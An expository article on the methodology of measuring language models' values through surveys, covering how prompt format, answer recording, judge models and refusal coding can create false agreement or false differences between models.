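# Elicitation artifacts and false agreement in the measured values of language models

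## Value surveys of language models and how two models can falsely agree

A value survey of a language model is a fixed set of questions, often borrowed from a human questionnaire, that researchers use to infer what the model favours. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. The questions may cover politics, morals, religion or the importance of family. Common sources are the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values and beliefs that began in 1981, and opinion polls by the Pew Research Center in the United States. Many researchers have also used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes.

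Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern that many later studies follow. They turned 1,498 Pew survey questions into prompts. They borrowed existing questions because experts had chosen the topics and worded the questions with care, multiple-choice items convert easily into prompts, and human answers exist for comparison. The surveys have grown since. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 242 rated items to 106 models, in about 31.8 million queries, and reduced each model's answers to ten scores, one for each basic value in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Such a list of scores is a model's value profile.

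Researchers who compare the profiles of many models often find that models from rival developers look much alike. The models may favour the same things, but the way a researcher asks the questions and records the answers can also produce the similarity, so the exact text the model receives and exactly what the researcher records both matter.

### One question in three forms

A survey can ask a model about the death penalty, for example, through an opinion question with listed answers, a statement to rate, or a choice between two outcomes.

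| Form | What the model reads | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice opinion question | Do you favour or oppose the death penalty for murder? | A. Strongly favour; B. Favour; C. Oppose; D. Strongly oppose |
| Rated statement | The death penalty is never justified. | Strongly disagree; disagree; agree; strongly agree |
| Choice between two outcomes | Which state of the world would you prefer? Option A: the United States abolishes the federal death penalty. Option B: the United States doubles its spending on railways. | A or B |

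Pew's polls use the multiple-choice form. The options usually run in order, say from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and there may be another option for refusing. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each answered with one of the four ratings in the table, none of which is neutral (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). Other surveys include a neutral option. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 is neutral.

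The choice between outcomes comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose 150 policy outcomes include abolishing the federal death penalty (the railways are only an illustration). A single choice reveals little, because a model might prefer one outcome while disapproving of both. So the researchers present many pairs and fit a score to each outcome, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often the model picks one over the other.

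The question's meaning differs slightly between forms. A model could oppose the death penalty in the first two rows of the table and still pick the railways in the last without contradicting itself. Two models may therefore agree in one form and disagree in another, even if both answer consistently.

A question in any of these forms becomes a forced choice if the model must pick one listed option and may not decline, qualify its answer or stay neutral. With a free-text question, the model instead answers in its own words, and a person or program codes the answer afterwards.

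### Two ways to record the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A researcher can record either these probabilities or the chosen token.

Reading before the pick means reading letter probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure. The prompt lists the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and so on as the next token, ignores every other token, and rescales what is left so that it sums to 1:

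$$p(k) = \frac{P(k)}{\sum_{j} P(j)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the model's probability for letter $k$, the sum runs over the listed letters, and $p(k)$ is the figure used in the survey.

The rescaling can hide a strong tendency to refuse. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and "B" 0.02, while most of the remaining 0.92 goes to words that open a refusal, such as "I" in "I can't take a position on this". After rescaling, the model appears to favour A by 75% to 25%, though someone who typed the question into a chat window would most likely see a refusal.

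The other method is to let the model write an answer and then identify its choice, either by searching the text for the option label or by having a second model classify the answer. To estimate how strongly the model leans, the researcher repeats the question and counts how often it chooses each option. This method is closer to what users see, but its estimates are coarse. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an option with a probability of 10%, which has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely.

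The two readings often differ, even though the model generates its text from the probabilities. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 of the Pew questions to six chat models and checked how often the most likely letter differed from the option the model then chose in its text. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Part of the gap came from refusals and from conversational openings such as "Sure", which take the letter's place at the start of the reply, but a considerable part was unrelated to refusals.

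One of their prompts included a dummy question, answered "Answer: C", to show the format. Given that prompt, the largest Llama 2 model assigned C the highest probability of any letter about 85% of the time, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. The choices in the text it generated were spread more evenly. Spacing can also matter, because many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens. Shen and colleagues found that switching from one set of tokens to the other could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

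Letter probabilities made more sense for base models, which came first. A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It follows instructions poorly, so its continuation of a survey question may be impossible to interpret, and comparing the probabilities of the answer letters is a reasonable alternative. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Look at the Text* and add that it weakens after post-training. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through methods such as training on instructions with example answers and on people's preferences between answers. It also gives the model its own patterns of opening a reply or declining a question. Developers may also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model can acquire the other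 model's answers and perhaps its ways of answering.

Not every model shows this gap. For one small open model, OLMo 7B, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared the letter probabilities with 100 generated answers per question and found almost no difference. The large mismatches that Wang, Ma and colleagues found come from models released in 2023, so they show that the gap can be wide but are a poor guide to its width in any current model. Researchers have to measure it for each model, with the prompt they are using.

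Researchers cannot always read a model's answer probabilities, because commercial developers may withhold token probabilities or expose only a few. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens. Samway and colleagues prefer to read probabilities, but when a model's interface does not supply them, they sample ten answers instead. This is sensible, but a study may then compare exact probabilities for one model with a count out of ten for another, and some of the difference will come from estimating the second model's probabilities from only ten answers.

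Studies differ in how they get answers from models. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies, of which 22 asked for a categorical answer such as an option or a score. Five of the 25 took the answer from token scores, and most of the others took it from generated text. A newer approach is to have the model state a probability for each option in words. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that these stated probabilities and the token probabilities can favour different answers to the same question. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting a closed answer from models imitating human respondents and found that the choice of method changed the results significantly.

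### Agreement and false agreement

On a single item, two models agree in the simplest sense if they choose the same option. This throws away information. Suppose one model puts 10% on "yes" and 90% on "no", and another puts 40% and 60%. Both choose "no", yet one is close to undecided. A finer measure compares the whole distributions. Santurkar and colleagues defined one for comparing models with people, and it works equally well between two models:

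$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two models' distributions over the answers to question $q$, $N$ is the number of options, and $Q$ is the set of questions. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. The term in brackets is agreement on one question, and its average over all questions is agreement on the survey. In the yes-or-no example, a probability of 0.3 moves one step, so agreement is 0.7. On a four-point scale, a model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly agree" score 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, whereas counting identical choices would give them zero. Researchers who work with value profiles usually correlate the two lists of scores instead.

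Researchers cannot determine from any of these formulas why two models' answers are similar. An elicitation artifact is a pattern in the answers caused by how the researcher asked for or recorded them, rather than by what the question is about. False agreement is measured similarity between models that results from an elicitation artifact.

For example, a survey prompt might offer the options "A. Favour the death penalty" and "B. Oppose the death penalty". Model X favours the death penalty and answers A. Model Y opposes it, but has a label bias that makes it reply "A" whenever it must answer with a letter. The survey therefore records perfect agreement between two models with opposite views. If the researcher swaps the two options, X answers B and Y still answers A, so their answers no longer match.

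A third model, Z, opposes the death penalty and has no label bias. Z answers B on the original prompt while Y answers A, so the survey shows a difference between two models that share a view. Y's label bias therefore creates both a false agreement with X and a false difference from Z, and nobody could predict the direction of the error without knowing about the bias. False differences also occur in real surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues surveyed 43 models and traced much of the apparent variation between them to the order and labels of the options.

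The method of recording answers can similarly distort the results. Libovický compared models with people. When one Mistral model reasoned in writing and the software sampled its tokens, the model came out about as close to Americans as Western countries are to each other. When the software always took the most likely token instead, the same model on the same questions came out further from Americans than Iranians are.

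The case of X, Y and Z assumes that a model has a view that the artifact can hide. In practice, a "view" can only mean a tendency that persists through changes that don't alter the question's meaning. Röttger and colleagues found such tendencies on some statements of the Political Compass Test, but on others GPT-3.5 agreed or disagreed depending on whether the prompt asked for its "thoughts" or its "view". When answers change that easily, two models may have no settled position to share, and agreement between them on the item means very little.

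### Why the cause of agreement matters

When models trained separately by rival companies give the same answers, the agreement may have a common cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar scores. They took this as a sign of "a shared factor", probably pretraining on overlapping data. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the value choices of every pair among ten models, regardless of their origin.

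Inferring from two models' similar answers that their training had a common cause assumes that nothing else the models shared could have produced the similarity. This assumption is doubtful in a survey, because every model receives the same prompt with the same options, and the same rule scores the replies. Agreement is evidence of a common cause in training only to the extent that we would expect less agreement without that cause. If two models whose training had nothing in common would also have both answered "A", then seeing "A" twice is not evidence of a common cause in training.

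The risk of false agreement depends on the study. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the results, so a preference for the letter A cannot explain their finding, though other features of the format might. Surveys can also produce false differences. A researcher may then credit one developer's training with producing distinctive values when the two models would have given the same answers if asked in a better way.

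## Choosing between forced and free-text answers

Most researchers who survey language models give them a list of answers to choose from, because the results are easy to count and compare. Röttger and colleagues objected that people ask chatbots about gun rights and other disputed subjects, but rarely as multiple-choice questions, so these surveys may measure behaviour that users never see. They tested this objection on the Political Compass Test in January 2024. Much of the later work on answer formats builds on their experiments, though the models they tested are now old.

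### What forcing does to the answers

The researchers first searched the literature and found 12 studies that had given the test to a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four ratings. Some authors thought such a prompt would reveal biases that the model otherwise doesn't show, while others needed answers that fitted the form. All 12 tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and only three did any robustness check beyond repeating the same prompt.

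Röttger and colleagues then tested ten chat models without requiring them to choose a rating. Each prompt gave one of the 62 statements with the four ratings listed underneath, and an answer counted as valid if it picked exactly one rating. A model's valid-answer rate is the share of prompts it answers in a form the scoring rule can use. Four of the ten models had a rate of zero, and the highest rate was about three quarters.

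Next they restored the demand to choose an answer, in four versions of increasing strength. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The second told the model that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die.

| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
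| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid answers under any instruction |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None for one, a single answer for the other | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2 chat (three sizes) | From 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with the plain instructions, stopped complying when the prompt added threats |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Complied best with the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under every instruction |
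| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Complied best with the mildest instruction |

The invalid answers were seldom empty. The researchers read 100 of them and found that the model nearly always stressed that it could not hold an opinion, but only 6 were refusals to answer. In 63 the model argued both sides of the statement, and in 22 it argued for one side. (How to code such replies is the subject of the next section.)

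Forcing an answer therefore affects which models a survey can compare, since GPT-4 would have dropped out of this one without it. It also hides one kind of real agreement. Two models that would both have set out the case for and against must each pick a side, and if they pick different sides, the survey records a difference between models that behave alike. If the instruction pushes both towards the same option, the survey records agreement on a position that neither would have taken otherwise.

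Röttger and colleagues conclude that when a model takes a side only because it is forced to, that side is poor evidence about the model. This seems right for claims about how a chatbot usually answers. The objection is weaker for claims about a system that will have to choose, such as a program that sorts applications into "approve" and "reject".

### From a list of options to an essay

For the remaining experiments, Röttger and colleagues used only the two models that complied best, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later version of GPT-3.5. They first kept the answer options and reworded the opening question in ten ways that should not matter, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass but moved a long way within it. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and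 −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That distance is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own website. Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23.

The researchers then used ten new prompts that gave no answer options and asked for a text expressing the model's opinion, such as a blog post or a reply to a reporter in the street. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing with it, or neither. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice wordings and disagreed under most of the free-text ones. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

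The reversals all went in one direction, so the change of format did more than add noise. The multiple-choice answers may show acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, or the free texts may show a tendency to disagree. The experiment doesn't show which, but either tendency could produce false agreement between models. Two authors classified 200 of the free texts by hand and found that 79% disagreed, 16% agreed and 5% did neither. Two unrelated models answering at those rates would match about 65% of the time (0.79² + 0.16² + 0.05²). Most of the changed answers also shifted the models' measured politics to the right on the economic axis and towards the libertarian end of the social axis.

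The free-text prompts in this experiment still told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, which let the researchers compare the two formats directly. The reversals therefore show how answers change when a model makes a forced choice in an essay instead of from a list, but not what the models would have written if they could have stayed neutral. The two sets of prompts also differed in more than answer format, since the multiple-choice prompts included the threat about losing a job, while the free-text prompts placed the model at a debate or on a podcast. Because the researchers picked the two models for their compliance, the reversal counts may not apply to models that resist such instructions.

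Free-text answers were somewhat more stable under rewording: Mistral contradicted itself on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13. Röttger and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the models' tendency to disagree, because a model that disagrees with nearly every statement has few chances to contradict itself.

### The same situations rated, chosen between and answered freely

A much larger comparison, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August 2026. It tested 35 configurations, each a fixed combination of a model and its settings, on 5,144 situations. The models were fairly small and open, and 15 of the configurations used base models. The situations came from four existing collections: 3,000 conflicts over the use of AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. Each situation came with ready-made responses, five for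 the social situations and two for the rest. Every configuration was given every situation in three tasks.

| Task | What the model does | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Reads one response at a time and says how close it is to its own thoughts, on six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" | The model endorses this response when nothing competes with it |
| Choice | Reads two responses, in both orders, and picks one | The model prefers this response in this conflict |
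| Free answer | Reads the situation alone and writes briefly what should be done and why | A named scoring program found this value in the text |

A scoring program assigned the ready-made responses and the free answers to Schwartz's ten values, which gave each configuration three value profiles, one each from its ratings, choices and free answers. The researchers compared the profiles by rank correlation, which is 1 if two profiles put the ten values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. Most of the 18 excluded configurations were base models, which often failed to produce an answer in the required form.

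These correlations between a model's own answers limit what a comparison between models can show. Suppose two models' ratings correlate at 0.9, but each model's ratings correlate at only 0.43 with its own free answers. The close match in ratings is then weak evidence that the two models would write similar advice.

The Chinese model GLM-4.7 favored different responses to a situation about divorce depending on the task. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between pairs, a different response won every comparison. In its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer, a plan and a way to regain control. Chetvergov and colleagues keep the three profiles separate rather than treat them as noisy readings of one preference, because an average would hide which task had produced which value. They also decline to pool them because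 no configuration met the requirement they had set in advance for a claim about shared profiles, which was usable value scores for at least 80% of the items in each of the four collections. For the same reason, they report the correlations as exploratory. They leave missing scores blank because filling them in as neutral would invent evidence.

The low correlations for free text probably overstate how much the models changed. The program scored the same ready-made responses for both the rating and choice profiles, which accounts for some of the 0.73 correlation between them. The free answers had to be scored separately, and the main program found no values in almost half of them. Missing so many values lowers any correlation with free text, even when a model's priorities have not changed.

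The researchers also gave the models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, a conventional questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The resulting value profile had almost no relation to the one from free answers (0.037 across 14 configurations), though the questions differed as well as the format. In another test, each model chose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses, which were shown in both orders because order affected the choices. In all 17 configurations with enough data, the model chose its own answer more often, usually by a wide margin. A model may favour its own style of writing, but a list of options can also leave out the answer the model would have given, in which case a forced choice records its second preference.

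### How far the formats agree

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found models more consistent than this. They used GPT-4 to write questions on more than 300 topics, about 8,000 questions in all with translations, and put them to several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They read the probabilities of the answer letters for multiple choice and had Llama 3 classify the stance of open-ended answers. They concluded that large models are relatively consistent across the two formats, as well as across rewordings, translations and related questions. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

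Part of the conflict with Röttger and colleagues comes from how each team measured consistency. Moore and colleagues measured the average distance between answer distributions. If a model reversed itself completely on a third of the questions and gave identical answers on the rest, its average distance would be only a third of the maximum, which might pass for reasonable consistency. Röttger and colleagues would count the same model as reversing itself on one statement in three. Moore and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, whereas the Political Compass Test offers statements to agree with, which leave more room for acquiescence. The models Moore and colleagues tested were also mostly newer, and many were larger than Mistral 7B.

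A model can be consistent in this sense without having a settled view. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than post-trained ones, but a model that split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" on every question would score as perfectly consistent. They also report that large models were at least as consistent as 165 human participants, but the participants answered rewordings and related questions, so this comparison doesn't cover the change from multiple choice to free text.

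Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, about ten political topics, both on a five-point scale and in free text. It varied loaded terms ("illegal immigrants" against "undocumented migrants") and loaded premises, such as a remark about pressure on public services. Loaded premises moved eight of the ten models more in free text, as the paper had predicted, but loaded terms moved nine of the ten more on the five-point scale. Because the tasks also differed between the two formats, the paper does not attribute these differences to format alone. For the seven open models, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases. The remaining cases are not necessarily all reversals, since one of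 the two answers may have been neutral.

A loaded term in a multiple-choice item can push several models to the same side and create false agreement between them. Free-text answers would reduce this effect, but they would usually worsen the false agreement created by a loaded premise. Swapping one term for its rival reversed GPT-6 Luna's side in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, compared with at most 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a loaded term could also create a false difference between these two models.

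A freer format may also bring out values that direct questions miss. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through twenty multi-turn role-play scenarios. At the peak of the scenarios, the models strongly expressed about 0.75 more value dimensions, out of ten, than under direct political questions, and they took firmer positions as each scenario went on. Two models' values might therefore look more or less alike under direct questions than in the scenarios.

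Current evidence suggests that a model usually takes the same side in both formats, but there are too many exceptions to ignore. The exceptions seem to be more common on controversial questions, which is a problem because value surveys tend to ask those.

### How a shared judge can create agreement

Survey researchers have long valued open questions because respondents can raise points that nobody foresaw and are less influenced by the designer's categories. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who use language models to imitate human respondents should ask open questions too. Of the 53 such studies it examined, only 11 included any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it. Researchers usually avoid free text because it takes more work to score. In most studies, a second language model, known as a judge, scores the answers, usually for every model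 in the comparison.

A shared judge can produce agreement by itself. Suppose two models take the same side on a share $a$ of the questions. Suppose also that on a share $b$ of the questions, unrelated to whether the models agree, the judge records "oppose" whatever the text says, perhaps because almost any discussion of the topic contains critical language. Measured agreement is then

$$a + b(1-a)$$

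because the judge turns every real disagreement on those questions into a match. If the models agree on half the questions and the judge has this habit on a fifth of them, measured agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Errors that strike each text independently have the opposite effect when agreement is high. If the judge confuses "support" and "oppose" in 10% of texts at random, two models that agree on 90% of questions will appear to agree on about 76%. A figure for the judge's accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases. The researcher also has to know whether the errors fall on the same questions for different models.

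Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, report a finding that could be vulnerable to this problem. They compared the value profiles of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on an abstract questionnaire and in answers about concrete conflicts. The models tended to shift together between the two, with benevolence and tradition rising in relative priority for all ten. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the majority direction on each value, whereas independent coin flips would give about 6.2. GPT-4o wrote the conflict questions from templates and scored every model's answers.

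Zhang and colleagues sensibly checked GPT-4o's scores against a second judge and three human annotators, with correlations between 0.735 and 0.804, and subtracted each model's own average to remove differences in style. But a constant shift in scores doesn't change a correlation. If GPT-4o scores most practical advice as benevolent, the benevolence score goes up for all ten models, and subtracting each model's average leaves most of that rise in place. The common movement may well be real, but it would be more convincing if it also appeared with a judge that had different scoring tendencies, or in human scores compared value by value.

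How much a judge distorts the scores depends on how clear the texts are. The GPT-4 classifier that Röttger and colleagues used matched the human labels in 99% of cases for Mistral and 100% for GPT-3.5, but the prompts for those texts had demanded a clear stance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues made no such demand and used three judges. Pairs of judges agreed on the category (for, neutral or against) for 70% to 78% of the open models' answers, but for only 40% to 58% of the three commercial models' answers. For the open models, the share of free-text pairs in which a loaded term reversed the answer was 7.8% with one judge and 20.5% with another. All three judges were also among the models tested, which could matter if a judge interprets its own answers more generously. The main framing effects were still positive and significant with all three judges.

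STONIC's five scoring methods disagreed even more on individual texts. One found several values in nearly every answer, while others rarely found more than one. Yet all five ranked the models almost identically for overall consistency, with correlations of at least 0.966. Chetvergov and colleagues warn against treating this as reassuring, because every version of the ranking includes the same measure of agreement between ratings and choices, which doesn't depend on the scorer.

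One way to avoid a shared judge is to let each model classify its own text. Ahnert and colleagues included this among their eight methods for imitating human respondents. They presented the same options in full or as letters, in the original order and reversed, and measured how often the answers matched, corrected for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, free text followed by self-classification scored 0.76, restricting the model's output to the listed options scored 0.74, and reading the probabilities of the first token scored 0.27. Free text therefore adds little for a researcher who only wants answers that stay the same when labels and order change, and it takes far more computing time. Self-classification also has a weakness when comparing values, because two models might label the same paragraph differently, which would create a false difference.

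### How answer length changes the result

Researchers who use free text must also decide how long the answers should be. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five small open models, each before and after post-training. In the short format, the model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, and Nair and Wang inferred from many such choices which of 301 values it favoured. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, putting the values it preferred first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear early scored high.

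The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. The long formats also differed from one another. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those from 5. Post-training improved consistency modestly. Some of the gap between short and long answers must come from the scoring, because the short format ranks values by which action wins and the long format by where an argument appears. Scoring can't explain the differences among the long formats, which all use the same rule. Random variation may explain part of them, since repeated long answers from the same model at the same length did not always agree, especially for OLMo 7B.

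Differences in response length can make models look either more different or more alike than they are. If one model writes 100 words by default and another writes 600, some of the difference between their profiles may come from length alone. If both write at great length, a scorer that only records which values are present will find most of them in both texts, and the models will look alike even if they prioritize different values. Fixing the length makes the comparison fairer, but the result then holds only for that length. Nair and Wang found less consistency on broad social questions than on everyday dilemmas, so a check done on everyday dilemmas may not carry over to a political survey.

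### A procedure for choosing and checking a format

The steps below combine the precautions in these studies with the calculations above. The sample sizes are rules of thumb.

1. Write down the claim before choosing the format. For a claim about what users read, the main format should be free text in response to the kind of request that users make. For a system that will have to select from a list, use a forced choice. If the claim concerns priorities under conflict, ask for choices between pairs. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to the setting tested, so a forced-choice study should say that models "choose alike when they must choose".

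2. Give every model about 30 questions with the options listed and no demand to pick one, and record the valid-answer rate for each model. If nearly all the answers are usable, leave the demand out. If they are not, use the mildest instruction that works, give every model the same one, and publish the unforced rates beside the results.

3. Draw a random subsample of at least 100 questions, with extra ones on controversial topics, and put them to every model in both formats. With 100 questions, an observed reversal rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Keep the subject matter identical. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) follows this design with politicians' social media posts: each model answers five direct questions about a post and also writes a reply to it and a comment on it.

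4. In the free-text arm, set a length and don't ask for a clear stance. Let the scoring categories include "argues both sides" and "gives no view". On some of the questions, add the demand for a stance and a second length, to see how much each one changes the answers.

5. Score the texts with two judges from different developers, neither of them under test. Have people code about 200 texts, spread evenly over the models, without knowing which model wrote which. Then list the judges' errors by question and by model. Errors that fall on the same questions and in the same direction for several models are a warning of false agreement. Scattered errors suggest that the study understates agreement.

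6. Run each format twice on the subsample. If a model's free answers barely match its own free answers from the first run, a poor match with its multiple-choice answers is no evidence that the format changed anything.

7. Compare how closely two models match within one format with how closely each model matches itself across formats. If the models resemble each other in multiple choice more than either resembles itself in free text, the format may be producing much of the likeness. Next look at how the two models compare in free text. If they still agree there, and the human codes confirm it, the models may share a tendency that depends on the situation. Agreement that disappears in free text, although repeated runs and judges are consistent, belongs to the forced-choice format, and the study should report it as such. If instead the models agree only in free text, inspect the judge's errors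 and the length of the answers before concluding that the forced choice had hidden a real likeness.

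## Handling refusals and neutral answers

A model may decline to pick an option in a forced-choice question, or set out both sides in a free-text answer without choosing a side. Researchers comparing two models have to decide how to count these replies, and when there are many of them, the decision can change measured agreement by tens of percentage points.

### What counts as a refusal

Researchers use "refusal" for at least five kinds of reply, which can have different causes. The examples below are replies to the question of whether abortion should be legal.

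| Kind of reply | Example | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | "I'd rather not take a side on this." | A trained rule about the topic |
| Disclaiming opinions | "As an AI, I don't have personal views." | A trained way of describing itself, whatever the topic |
| Arguing both sides | "Supporters say… Opponents say…" | A trained preference for balance, or a case that is close |
| Asking for clarification | "Do you mean at any stage of pregnancy?" | A question that leaves something out |
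| Unreadable output | A reply that stops mid-sentence, or "2 or 3" | A length limit, or trouble with the format |

Most of the 100 invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues read fell into more than one category. The two coders disagreed about 18 of the 100, and in 10 of these cases only one coder had called the reply a refusal. A model that picks the midpoint of a scale, by contrast, has given an answer.

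The definition of refusal can change a finding. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examined political requests and counted a reply as a refusal only if the model openly declined. Hedged replies that gave part of the requested help made up 22.0% of political answers in Chinese and 2.2% in English. When only open refusals counted, Chinese-developed models had a refusal rate 18.4 percentage points higher for requests about China. The gap was 32.3 points when partial answers counted too.

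Programs that detect refusals can also discard real answers. The program in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) checks how a reply begins, and its list of refusal openings includes "no," and "no.". In a value survey, it would count "No, the death penalty is wrong" as a refusal, even though the model has answered the question. If two models opened every negative answer this way, the program would leave only the items on which both said yes, and their measured agreement would be 100% however often they disagreed.

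A scoring program may also treat a refusal as ordinary text. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested HurtLex, a list of hurtful words, and found that every refusal contained a match. The software had split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. Refusals scored as cleaner than ordinary answers on another word list. Researchers therefore need to separate refusals from answers before scoring either.

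Unreadable output often has a technical cause. Some providers count a model's hidden reasoning towards the limit on reply length, so the model can run out of room before finishing its answer. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found replies cut off this way, raised the limit and repeated the judging. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified the responses of eight models before scoring them. On one set of questions, which asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes, 71.9% of responses were valid and 8.6% were refusals, so counting every invalid response as a refusal would have more than tripled the refusal rate.

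### How each treatment changes agreement

Suppose two models take a survey of 100 yes-or-no items. Both refuse the same 60. On the other 40, they give the same answer to 36 and different answers to 4.

| Treatment | Measured agreement | What it assumes about the 60 refused items |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refused items | 36/40 = 90% | The models would agree as often as they do elsewhere |
| Code refusals as neutral | 96/100 = 96% | Both models hold the same middle position |
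| Split the vote between yes and no | 96% when comparing distributions; about 66% when drawing one answer at random for each model | Both models are indifferent |
| Force an answer | Anywhere from 36% to 96% | The forced answers show how the models lean |
| Keep refusal as its own category | 36% same answer, 4% different answers, 60% both refuse | Nothing |

The survey contains no evidence about how the models lean on the 60 refused items. If they lean in opposite directions on all of them, underlying agreement is 36%. If they lean the same way on all of them, it is 96%. In general, let $a$ be the share of items on which both models answer and match, and $d$ the share on which both answer and differ. Then

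$$a \le \text{underlying agreement} \le 1-d$$

The distance between these bounds equals the share of items that at least one model refused. In this example, coding refusals as neutral gives the upper bound, the highest agreement that the data allow. (The bounds also assume that each model has some leaning to find, which may be untrue of questions on which its answers change with the wording.)

Neutral coding errs in the other direction if the models refuse different items. Suppose each model refuses 30 items that the other answers, and the remaining 40 stay as before. Dropping the refused items still gives 90%, and the bounds are still 36% and 96%. But a neutral code never matches a yes or a no, so measured agreement falls from 96% to 36%. Two models with identical leanings could look like opponents only because they refuse different questions. (A graded scale that gives partial credit for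 near matches would reduce the fall.)

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found large effects of this kind in real data. The audit used a slope to measure how strongly each model's answers followed the user's political identity. It calculated the slope first with refusals left out, then with each refusal scored as 5, the midpoint of the scale. On abortion, DeepSeek's slope fell from 1.53 to 0.36 and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02, so the two models looked much more alike. On climate, Gemma's slope rose from 0.20 to 0.69, because it refused mainly sceptical users and the added midpoints lowered those users' scores. Midpoint coding is a poor way to measure which side a model would take, though it may be a fair way to measure the effect on readers if someone who reads a both-sides reply comes away with a middle position.

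Splitting a vote evenly between two options when a model refuses to choose treats the refusal as indifference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and gave each option half a vote whenever a response could not be parsed. The outcomes included saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities, and a model might decline such a choice because of a rule against making it. Half-votes pull the fitted scores of the two outcomes together. This may make two models look more alike if they refuse the same pairs, and can create a false difference if only one refuses. Neither effect will be large if few responses are unparseable.

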